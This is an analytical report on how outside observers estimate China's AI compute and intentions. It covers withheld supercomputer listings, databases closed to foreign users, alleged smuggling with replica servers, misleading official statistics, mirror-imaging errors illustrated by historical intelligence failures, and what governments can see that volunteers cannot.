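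The number of Chinese systems on the TOP500 list fell from 134 in June 2023 to 63 in November 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. By November 2026 it was 18, compared with 163 for the US, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Old machines drop off the list as faster ones join it, so a country that submits few new ones gradually disappears. Someone who took these counts at face value would wrongly conclude that China had been dismantling its supercomputers.

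Specialists were harder to mislead. Scientific papers entered for a supercomputing prize mentioned two of the missing machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, so outsiders knew roughly what China had. Some thought China was ahead. In 2023 Dongarra said the US was probably losing to China in the largest class of machine. If Chinese officials wanted to look weaker, the secrecy may have had the opposite effect on specialists.

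In June 2026 China reversed course and submitted LineShine, a Shenzhen machine that took first place on the TOP500 list with 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It was more than 20 times as fast as the top Chinese machine on the list seven months earlier. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters that the surprise was China's wish for recognition, not the machine's speed.

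The disclosure was selective. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, describes the machine in detail but notes that the processor's exact model, manufacturer and production process "are not stated". Analysts of export controls would most like to have those facts.

First place also makes LineShine sound more important for AI than it is. Dongarra puts its peak 8-bit speed at about 40 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or only about 20,000 H100e. That is a quarter of the estimate for Huawei's Horinger data center and less than 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) presents the November result as proof of China's leading position in supercomputing. Everything the newspaper reports about the ranking can be true and still mislead readers about AI compute.

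American companies keep machines off the list too. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine wouldn't make the top five if the big cloud companies submitted theirs.

### The databases that closed to foreigners

In 2023, foreign researchers lost access to many of the Chinese records they had relied on. On April 1, China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main academic database, suspended overseas access to theses, conference proceedings, census data and statistical yearbooks, according to the German library service CrossAsia. The company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha had also become inaccessible to users abroad, and the financial data provider Wind restricted access, according to Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023). An investingLive summary of Wall Street Journal reporting also lists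 patents and procurement documents among the restricted records.

The Journal reported that the restrictions on databases "began in earnest" after studies based on public information alarmed senior Chinese officials (quoted in ChinaTalk by Schneider and Zhang, 2023). In one of the studies, Georgetown's CSET used thousands of purchasing records to show how the Chinese military obtained American-designed AI chips, and described how the US could stop it, according to BNN Bloomberg. CSET confirmed that it was notified in March of changes to its CNKI access, but its spokeswoman said it did not know the cause.

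CrossAsia attributed the suspension of the CNKI collections to new Chinese security rules for digital services and a pending regulatory review, so CSET's work may not have been the main reason. Both explanations could be true, since officials already tightening control of data could have prioritized the records foreign analysts were using.

The restrictions hindered new research and also made old research harder to check. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) explains that several US government reports had cited Qichacha, which now asked for a Chinese phone number, so readers abroad could no longer easily check those citations. Researchers who had saved copies of the pages could still show the evidence.

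Denial was incomplete here too, since Reuters and C4ADS both found Chinese purchasing records for restricted chips in 2026. But missing records have been weaker evidence since 2023 that nothing was bought. A search that finds no purchases by a military university may now only mean that foreigners can't see the right database.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The best-documented allegation of outright deception about AI chips comes from the Supermicro smuggling case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers where a Southeast Asian company was supposedly storing the real ones, which had gone to China. The defendants allegedly used the replicas for the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025 and later prepared some of them for an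 inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

These are allegations, and the main defendant has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). If they are true, the deception targeted inspectors, who had better access than volunteers can expect to get. The case shows why someone has to check that the machines work as well as count them. Even a working server may later be moved, if the unproven reports about how DeepSeek got its Blackwell chips are true.

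Paperwork can also be forged. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, for allegedly helping to forge documents to hide exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

### Official figures that mislead without a lie

China's official compute totals can cause large errors even if nobody falsifies them. The industry ministry put the country's AI computing power at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Six months later, the official figure was 788 exaflops. China can't plausibly have added almost eight times its existing capacity in half a year. Tao notes that the second figure is for 16-bit operations. The first may be for 32-bit operations, since Hanso (2025) describes the government's 2025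 target of 300 exaflops that way. An Nvidia A100 can do up to 16 times as many 16-bit operations as ordinary 32-bit ones, so the change of format could explain the whole jump.

The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) shows how a gap that comes mostly from differing definitions can be reported as hidden computing power. The 6,000 comes from dividing China's official total for March 2026, 1,882 exaflops, by the combined speed of its machines on the Top500 list. The article explains that the official total would be only 120 to 230 exaflops by the list's stricter standard. That reduces the ratio to about 400 to 700, and much of the remaining gap probably exists because the official total includes commercial data centers that nobody submits to the list.

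Translation can add another error. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) translates the share of rack space that has servers in it, 71.4%, as the "overall utilization rate of computing facilities". A tracker who read only the English article could conclude that China's chips were in use more than two-thirds of the time, which would greatly change an estimate based on demand.

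None of this proves that officials meant to mislead anyone. An analyst can avoid most of these mistakes by finding the original definition of a figure, and should treat the figure as unusable if there isn't one.

### Which signs are hardest to fake?

Trackers should give more weight to signs that are harder to fake, because those are less likely to be fake. Nobody has measured how hard these signs are to fake for AI, so the order below is a judgment.

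| Sign, from most to least expensive to fake | What a fake would require | How hard the true sign is to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling equipment | Constructing a campus and running its equipment | Hard for the largest sites, easier for small ones |
| Trade records from two countries | False entries that match in both | Fairly easy in one country, harder in both |
| Published weights | A model that can really do the tasks | Easy, because the developer can keep them private |
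| Benchmark scores | Favorable tests, or training on the questions | Easy |
| Company statements | A press release | Easy |
| Anonymous posts | A few minutes | Not applicable |

The last column matters because a sign can be very hard to fake and still take no effort to hide. A strong published model proves that its developer can make one, but a developer that publishes only weak models may have a better one in-house. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a main difficulty in testing another country's AI is making sure the right model is being tested.

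An expensive sign is also reliable only for what it shows directly. A company is unlikely to build a fake site like Horinger, but it could build a real data center and let outsiders assume it is full. Half-empty data centers are common in China, so trackers could overestimate a company's compute even without deception.

Some company statements should rank higher than they do in the table. Listed companies such as Cambricon face penalties for false accounts, and outsiders can compare a construction announcement with satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists did in Ajman. A company's registration is very weak evidence. Two Chinese companies with clearance to buy restricted Nvidia chips had empty offices and unknown addresses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

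There is a good argument that large-scale deception would fail. Decoys the size of a data center are expensive, and money spent on them can't buy chips. A deceiver would also have to keep the power supply, customs records, company accounts and published models consistent with one another for years, while everyone involved kept quiet. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers to be effective in exposing violations of AI agreements, even by well-resourced governments. They also recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, because chips come from a few factories that inspectors could monitor.

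The earlier example shows how much several signs help, and when they don't. Suppose an analyst sees three separate signs, each of which appears in 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones:

| What the other side can do if the claim is false | Chance that the claim is true after all three signs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| Fake all three together 5% of the time | 90% |
| Fake each one separately, half the time | 70% |
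| Fake all three together half the time | 50% |

In the last row, the three signs provide no evidence, because one successful operation produces all of them. It is very hard to fake a building, a customs record and a working model in one operation, but easy to produce three news stories that rely on the same anonymous source. The argument from cost is therefore strong for large data centers but much weaker for smuggling, where trackers depend on a few reports and sellers' own claims.

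No one has publicly proven a large deception about AI compute. The Supermicro case comes closest, but it hasn't reached a verdict, and the alleged replicas disguised where the servers were rather than how many existed. The lack of proven cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful deception would go undetected. Hiding information is routine, however, and trackers are more likely to miss real chips than to count ones that don't exist.

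### Why crowds have extra risks

Anyone can join an open project, including people who want it to fail. Suppose five volunteers estimate China's compute at 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 million H100e, an average of 2.8 million. One hostile participant who enters 10 million raises the average to 4 million. The median rises only to 2.9 million, so organizers can limit the damage by using the median. But if that participant enters 10 million from each of five accounts, half of the estimates are fake and the median rises to 6.6 million.

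Organizers can mix in questions with known answers to find careless contributors, but a patient impostor would answer those correctly and lie only about the site that mattered. Small projects are especially vulnerable to this. The self-described high school student who marked up one of Geo4Nonpro's Syrian sites seems to have been sincere, but the organizers would have had trouble telling if the student had been lying.

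Planted documents may be a bigger danger than planted people. Wirtz explains that deception often works better when the target seems to discover the information by accident, and names academics, business travelers and the media as possible channels. Volunteers who search obscure websites are looking for this kind of discovery. To check a document, they can ask who else could have found it and whether other evidence supports its claim.

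Anyone can now use AI to make a convincing picture of a server room. Such a picture would be harder to check than the fake video of Evin prison, because satellite images don't show the inside of a building.

Social media also rewards whoever posts first. While one volunteer spends a week checking a leaked invoice, another may publish it and get the attention. A deceiver only needs to fool the fastest volunteer, because news sites may then repeat the claim and make it look confirmed.

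Publishing a method shows the target what to hide. Chinese developers now know about the traces that Unemployment Labs found in the weights. Physical signs are harder to hide. Even if Huawei reads Epoch AI's explanation of how to estimate power from cooling equipment, it will still need to remove the heat its chips produce.

Trackers could keep some of their methods secret or delay publishing them, but outsiders would then be unable to find their mistakes. The errors found so far, such as the misidentified cooling equipment in Wisconsin and the wrong count of Amazon's chips, were honest ones, so most trackers have more to gain from openness than from secrecy. But if a tracker relies on a sign that the target could easily remove, it may want to collect as many cases as possible before disclosing how the sign works.

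## Do outside observers read Chinese intentions through their own?

Observers can also misread another country when nobody is deceiving them. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes mirror-imaging as filling gaps in knowledge by assuming the other side will act as one's own side would. In 1977, for example, US agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because they couldn't think of an enemy against whom South Africa could use a bomb, but the country went on to build six.

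Heuer accepted that analysts sometimes know too little about a foreign leader's thinking to do anything but assume the leader reasons as they do, but he advised them never to put much confidence in the result. The risk of misreading is greatest when trackers try to learn what the Chinese government intends.

### India's nuclear tests

On May 11, 1998, India began a series of nuclear tests that surprised the US government. The party that came to power in March had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", as Best (1998) recounts in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*. In April, Indian leaders told US officials that they were reviewing their security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty.

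Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, told reporters that US officials had expected the party to treat its manifesto as Western politicians often treat theirs. They also couldn't see why India would give up economic benefits to conduct a test. Jeremiah called this the "everybody thinks like us" mindset.

India had also hidden the preparations. According to Clark (2021), teams worked at night, returned heavy equipment to its usual places by dawn and covered the shafts with camouflage netting. US diplomats had protested earlier preparations in 1995, which may have taught India what American satellites could see. Jeremiah thought the agencies' failure and India's secrecy were about equally to blame. The two probably reinforced each other, since analysts who don't expect a test have less reason to look hard for one.

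### The missile gap

In the 1950s, US analysts filled a gap in their evidence with fear instead. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, they tried to estimate how many intercontinental missiles it would soon have. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the official estimates:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
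| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |

Even the last estimate was somewhat high. The Soviet Union had deployed only two of these missiles by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

The analysts had reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment didn't rule it out. That was sensible, because they couldn't monitor most of the country. But it also gave them no reason to lower the estimate when they found nothing. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the agencies had no definitive proof that Siberia wasn't full of missiles until a satellite mission in late 1961.

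This error also involved some mirror-imaging. The analysts thought the missiles were so valuable that Moscow would build them quickly and steadily. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first type and wait for a better one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

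The numbers were also easy to misread because, until January 1960, the Pentagon told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could have, not how many it probably would have. Recorded Future considers the missile gap a better analogy than Sputnik for Western fears of Chinese AI, partly because US leaders had such poor data for so long. The analogy has limits, though, because anyone can download and test a Chinese model.

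### Is China racing to build AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The recommendation was about American policy and isn't evidence of what China was doing.

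Some evidence does support the idea of a race. In the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI has long been a critical objective of Chinese state planning. The government's 2017 AI plan called for work on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". But 通用, the word translated as "general", can also mean "general-purpose", so the phrase doesn't have to refer to AGI in the American sense. CSET found that Chinese scientific papers support the country's public claim to be working toward AGI.

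Several Chinese company leaders talk openly about AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, but treats them as exceptions in an industry that discusses AGI less than Silicon Valley does. High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) contrasts technology leaders, who talk about AGI, with policymakers, who don't seem focused on a race to it. Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress in April 2026 draws a similar contrast. Chan also wrote the other two pieces, so all three represent one expert's opinion.

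Total AI spending in China and the US shows little about either country's goals, because a data center can train a frontier model or run chatbots for factories. Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition* cites a Bank of America projection of 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to $98 billion) of Chinese AI investment in 2025, with up to 400 billion yuan from the government. Recorded Future gave a projection of over $320 billion for the US that year, and Brookings reports that four American companies alone have announced $650 billion for 2026.

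The case against a race starts with China's own plans. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for 70% AI penetration in key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) discusses the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the first since modern AI became popular. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) says that this plan centralizes control over where data centers are built, and that China's priority is cheap, open-weight AI for export. In July, Xi Jinping promised to help other countries develop AI and to train thousands of people across the developing world, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also describes officials as focused on control and domestic use.

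These priorities fit the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their economies, even if someone else invented it. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at research. If so, the emphasis on adoption may be an attempt to fix that weakness.

In April 2026, Andrew Lohn of CSET made a similar argument to the commission that had proposed the AI Manhattan Project. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, he said that US companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China's race is "to maximize reach" (Lohn, 2026). He warned against projecting America's fixation on the frontier onto China.

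China's behavior is better evidence of its intentions than its speeches are. Beijing has held back the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, even though Chinese developers are short of compute. If it expected a race to AGI to be decided within two years, it would probably have let the chips in. It might hold them back if it were preparing for a much longer contest, because it would then want to stop depending on American chips.

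Other evidence from 2026 makes the picture less clear. Tan reports that regulators were discussing whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, which suggests that they see those models as strategic. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a bottom-up AGI movement that is gradually gaining influence among top policymakers. It also says that Chinese labs may already be doing work that Silicon Valley would recognize as a step toward AGI, even if the labs don't call it that. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a possible example. State-backed organizations in Wuhan are putting AI into businesses and daily life, which an American analyst could easily classify as applications work, but part of the aim is for the AI to learn from them and develop into AGI.

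Much of the disagreement comes from treating different claims as one:

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Some Chinese companies want to build AGI | Strong, since their leaders say so and their models are months behind the best |
| The government wants China to lead the world in AI | Strong, since the 2017 plan set this as a goal for 2030 |
| The government is running a crash program to reach AGI first | Weak |

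Recorded Future judged in 2025 that both countries "almost certainly" see leadership in the race to AGI as critical to national security. The evidence for the first two claims doesn't justify that much confidence about the Chinese government. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race narrative "powerful, yet misleading", a view that fits the third claim better than the first.

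How outside observers read Chinese intentions affects American policy. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes hearing that the US can't slow down AI development because China won't, often from people who had just said they weren't China experts. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) argues that Silicon Valley has used the Chinese threat to resist regulation. The companies' interest in the claim is a reason to check it carefully, but doesn't make it false.

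### The Beijing Military City argument

Public plans wouldn't mention a secret program, so some people look for one elsewhere. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a huge military complex southwest of Beijing could hide a data center for training AGI. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and presents this as a personal opinion.

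| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The site covers about 1,500 acres and has heavy security | Reported from satellite images |
| Some of the construction is underground | Inferred from those images |
| The site will be a military command center | Expected by military experts, according to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* |
| A nearby lake could cool computers and partly mask their heat | Possible, but nobody has reported seeing it |
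| The site contains a large AI data center | Assumed |
| The government has a covert AGI program | Assumed |

Size, security and underground construction are expected of a command center, so they don't help to tell the two explanations apart. Webster also compares the site with Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, which the post describes as about 92 acres. That figure seems to be the floor area of Meta's buildings, 4 million square feet. The campus covers about 2,250 acres, more than the military complex.

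Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, but adds that a government with a covert program would hide the evidence. If people who believe in such a program expect searches to find nothing, then finding nothing cannot count against their belief. Analysts of Soviet missiles had the same problem.

An analyst can make the claim testable by asking what a secret campus would need. At the ratio of power to compute that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site, matching the 1.1 million H100e of Colossus 2 would take about 2,300 MW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. It would also take about 60% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated were in China this spring. The following observations would therefore count against a campus of that size:

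- no new power plant or high-voltage lines that could supply it
- a lake that freezes as usual in winter
- enough known Chinese data centers to account for most of the country's chips

None of these would rule out a much smaller data center, but that would be a much less surprising claim, since a modern command center may well have one.

### Underestimating China

Western observers have also underestimated what China could do. Many were surprised in 2023 that SMIC could make Huawei's 7-nanometer phone processor without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which US allies wouldn't sell to China. But Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) of the research firm Rhodium Group point out in *Silent Saboteurs* that TSMC and Samsung had both briefly mass-produced 7-nanometer chips with older machines. Both companies printed the pattern in several steps, then switched to EUV because it needs fewer steps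 and produces fewer defective chips.

A company with access to EUV has little reason to keep using the older method. SMIC had no such access, and the state could help cover its losses. Anyone who asked what a Western chipmaker would do could therefore have missed a well-known option.

DeepSeek's R1 caused a similar shock in January 2025. Goujon and colleagues note that it came a week after the US announced its worldwide licensing scheme, and only four months after OpenAI introduced the first model of this type. They thought competitors were bound to appear quickly, but still found it shocking that a little-known Chinese startup was first. DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price. American Affairs attributes the surprise partly to a persistent myth that Chinese companies can only copy, but adds that people then overstated DeepSeek's technical advances.

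The Rhodium analysis is sometimes useful to skeptics of the AGI race, but its main criticism is that Washington underestimated what China could do. Goujon and colleagues question whether US controls can stop China from making chips and selling AI abroad. An analyst who underestimates China's capabilities can still exaggerate its intentions.

### American habits in the measurements

Assumptions can also enter an estimate before anyone asks about intentions. Several of the tools that trackers use on China come from American practice:

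| Tool | American assumption | What it can miss in China |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing sites by open-air substations | Utilities leave equipment in view | Substations inside buildings |
| Counting H100 equivalents | Nvidia's speed is the right measure | Chips with slow calculation but fast memory |
| Searching for giant training sites | The leading developers build huge campuses | Compute spread over many smaller sites |
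| Ranking models on difficult tests | The goal is the most capable model | Cheap models that many people use |

The search for giant sites is probably the most misleading of these. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced across every region of China by mid-2024. Webster's argument also depends on the American pattern, because it assumes that anyone trying to build AGI would want one massive campus. Training is easier at a single site, but a country with other goals, or with chips already scattered among local governments, may not build such a campus.

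Trackers who want to know how China is doing by its own standards could also measure adoption. Green European Journal reports that Chinese open-weight models are among the most downloaded in the world. Downloads are a rough measure, because a person may download a model and never use it. Patents are a worse measure of adoption. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, compared with 12.1% for the US, but a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention.

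### Do the remedies work?

Warning people about mirror-imaging doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Davis (2008), a CIA veteran of about 50 years, writes in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts* that no amount of forewarning can prevent such errors, even among experienced analysts. They resemble optical illusions, which people still see after someone has pointed them out. According to CIA's *Revisiting Sherman Kent's Defense*, a 2005 review of the agency's critiques of past failures found mirror-imaging among the common errors.

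Knowing the language and the country helps analysts with ordinary work but can fail them when something unusual happens. In August 1978, a senior US analyst who spoke Farsi and had worked on Iran for more than 20 years said that the country was not even in a "pre-revolutionary" situation. The shah fell five months later. Davis calls this the paradox of expertise, in which experts have more to unlearn before they can accept that an old pattern has ended.

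Trackers of Chinese AI still need people who read Chinese, if only to avoid basic mistakes. The volunteer-compiled *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025) warns that machine translation doesn't explain why an official chose a particular word, and that the government's own English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese. It adds that China "is not a monolith", so readers should be wary of claims about what "China" wants.

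Analysis of competing hypotheses hasn't done well in experiments. Davis thinks it and similar methods might have exposed hidden assumptions in past failures, but this is a judgment from experience. The method's first step, writing down the other explanations, may be the most useful one here. Someone who lists "China wants self-sufficiency" next to "China wants AGI first" will at least notice that a new chip factory fits both.

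Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts, but that has a poor record too. Shortly before India's nuclear tests, a respected American scholar wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the new government was unlikely to go openly nuclear. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959 and still greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. Best doubted that outside experts would be enough to overcome analysts' mindsets.

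Reviewers who come from China or trained there might catch mistakes that others miss, such as reading a stock phrase in a plan as a new policy. No published trial seems to have tested whether they make estimates more accurate. They would bring their own assumptions, and an engineer from a Chinese startup may know little about what the military wants. Some would also take a personal risk by commenting in public.

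Fixing indicators in advance is promising because it makes surprises harder to explain away, but analysts have to stick to them. A supervisor told Davis that analysts watching Egypt and Syria before the 1973 war with Israel decided not to issue a warning until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for another, and then another, until the war had started. Heuer describes Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, which found that whenever signs of an attack conflicted with analysts' broad assumptions, the analysts favored their assumptions.

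Trackers could make this harder by publishing their indicators and letting someone else judge the results. For the AGI question, the list might look like this:

| What to watch through 2027 | Would suggest a state race to AGI | Would suggest other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of H200s | Beijing approves as many as companies want | It keeps holding them back |
| Scarce Chinese chips | The state directs most of them to one or two developers | It spreads them among regions and industries |
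| Strongest models | The state stops companies from publishing weights | Companies keep publishing them |
| Targets in new plans | Specific AI capabilities by a deadline | Rates of adoption |

These signs are matters of judgment, and each could have another cause. For example, Beijing might restrict open weights to prevent misuse. Several changes together would be much stronger evidence than one.

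A larger crowd won't remove an assumption that its members share. If people's other mistakes are independent, then:

Expected squared error = shared error² + individual variance ÷ number of people

Suppose the evidence justifies a 20% chance that Beijing is running a crash program. If a shared assumption makes everyone start 30 percentage points too high, and individual mistakes typically shift each estimate by 20 points in either direction, one person's typical error is about 36 points. The average of 100 people's estimates is still wrong by about 30 points, and adding 10,000 more people hardly changes that.

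Recruiting people with different assumptions can help. If half the crowd were instead 10 points too low, the shared error would fall from 30 points to 10. But people from different countries may still share the same assumptions. Jeremiah said several other governments hadn't expected India's tests either, and in 1973 American analysts were reassured that the Israelis also thought war was unlikely.

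## What can governments see that volunteers cannot, and how could the two work together?

Governments can get some facts that volunteers can't, because they can intercept messages, recruit informants and force companies to answer questions. Adding more volunteers doesn't help if none of them can get those facts either.

### What only governments can obtain

Many of the gaps that public trackers report match something a government could collect:

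| What governments can obtain | Gap it could help fill | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Export licenses and exporters' reports | How many H200s US companies have lawfully shipped to China | Where the chips went after delivery |
| Customs files on individual shipments | Whether the $3.2 billion gap in Malaysia's server trade comes from smuggling or from sales through Hong Kong | Shipments with false papers |
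| Records and testimony that companies must provide | How much American cloud capacity serves Chinese companies | Cloud companies in other countries |
| Intercepted communications | Who arranged a shipment, or which chips trained a model | Conversations the agency doesn't collect or misunderstands |
| Human sources | Unreleased models, the contents of a building, officials' intentions | Anything the source doesn't know or lies about |
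| Classified satellite images | Small cooling equipment, and activity between commercial images | The chips inside a building |

In August 2019, President Trump posted what appeared to be a classified image of an Iranian launch site. Outside analysts estimated that each pixel covered about 10 cm of ground. Epoch AI counts cooling fans using images with pixels of about 30 cm. Sharper images would reduce mistakes about cooling equipment.

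The power to demand answers would probably help most with remote access, since American cloud companies wouldn't answer ChinaTalk's questions about their Chinese customers. Congress has more leverage. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that House lawmakers questioned Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. At a Senate hearing two days later, Huang publicly acknowledged smuggling but didn't give a number. The private session may have produced more detail, but trackers don't have access to it.

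### Where governments fall short

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had $122 million for enforcement in the 2026 budget year. The servers in the Supermicro case were allegedly worth about 20 times that amount. The enforcement unit had 299 positions, including 25 officials overseas, and it also handles cases involving chipmaking machines, design software and other goods.

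Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle and should be "orders of magnitude larger". The budget request for the unit was more modest, at $301 million and 669 positions. The administration asked for $450 million for the whole bureau, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Money may not be the only problem, since Congress's auditor, GAO, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016.

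This backlog matters for public estimates of smuggling, because the number of public cases depends partly on the size of BIS's staff. If a larger staff led to more prosecutions, anyone using Epoch AI's method would need to assume a higher detection rate, or the estimate would rise even if smuggling hadn't. The rise in penalties that Kessler reported, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, likewise shows tougher enforcement but is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled.

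Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. They couldn't work out why Kessler's 2025 figure for Huawei's chip production was so far below their own estimates, because its method wasn't published. Even members of Congress can have trouble getting information. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand records about the enforcement of chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

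### Rules on rented chips

BIS has limited authority over the compute China rents through the cloud, which is the part trackers understand least. It doesn't consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It can attach conditions to chip sales, as it did for the H200, but that is different from licensing the rental itself.

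| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Make US cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs | Apparently never finalized |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS require licenses for remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House in January, with no sign of a Senate vote |
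| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse | Introduced in June |
| BIS interim rule, November 2026 | Tighten restrictions on chip sales to some data centers abroad | Issued |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that the House used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress on July 30. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

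The Cloud Security Act is weaker because reporting would be voluntary, as IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) explains. A cloud company may prefer not to report a suspicious customer that it earns money from.

Congress may also act through the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In early December, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the full Senate to pass the bill's export-control measures (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

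None of these measures would necessarily help public trackers, because companies would give customer information to the Commerce Department, and US law generally keeps license applications confidential.

### How US agencies treat open sources

In March 2024, ODNI and the CIA published a strategy for 2024 to 2026 that called open-source intelligence the "INT of first resort". The agencies planned to share the data they buy, coordinate their collection, develop new tools and train more specialists. The clearest public result is the citation standard of December 2024. The agencies don't seem to have published any evidence that the strategy made their analysis more accurate.

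In 2020, CSET researchers proposed a bigger change, a national center to monitor foreign science and technology from open sources. They argued that agencies built to collect secrets tend to neglect public information. The US doesn't seem to have created such a center. A permanent one could pay for translation and archiving, which volunteers struggle to keep up, especially since China restricted foreign access to its databases.

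Congress already uses outside work on Chinese AI. Kyle Chan and CSET's Andrew Lohn testified in April 2026, and a House committee's 2025 report on DeepSeek cited SemiAnalysis's estimate of the company's chips. But a citation doesn't show that an estimate is accurate, because a committee may choose the one that best supports its argument. No court seems to have relied on a public tracker's estimate of China's compute. Prosecutors have to prove what happened to particular shipments, and a national total doesn't show that.

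### Finding sites for inspectors

Public evidence would have a smaller role in enforcing an international AI agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks, each of which might eventually detect violations by itself:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
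- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues place open-source information and satellite images outside the six, among 15 supplementary methods that are too limited or too easy to evade to rely on alone. These two would mainly be used to identify suspicious sites for inspectors to visit.

A made-up example shows why inspections are necessary. Suppose five of 1,000 large buildings contain undeclared AI chips, and a crowd flags 80% of those five and 5% of the ordinary buildings. Inspectors would have about 54 buildings to check instead of 1,000, but only four of them, or about 7%, would contain undeclared chips. The crowd would also miss one hidden site, so checking only the flagged buildings wouldn't prove compliance.

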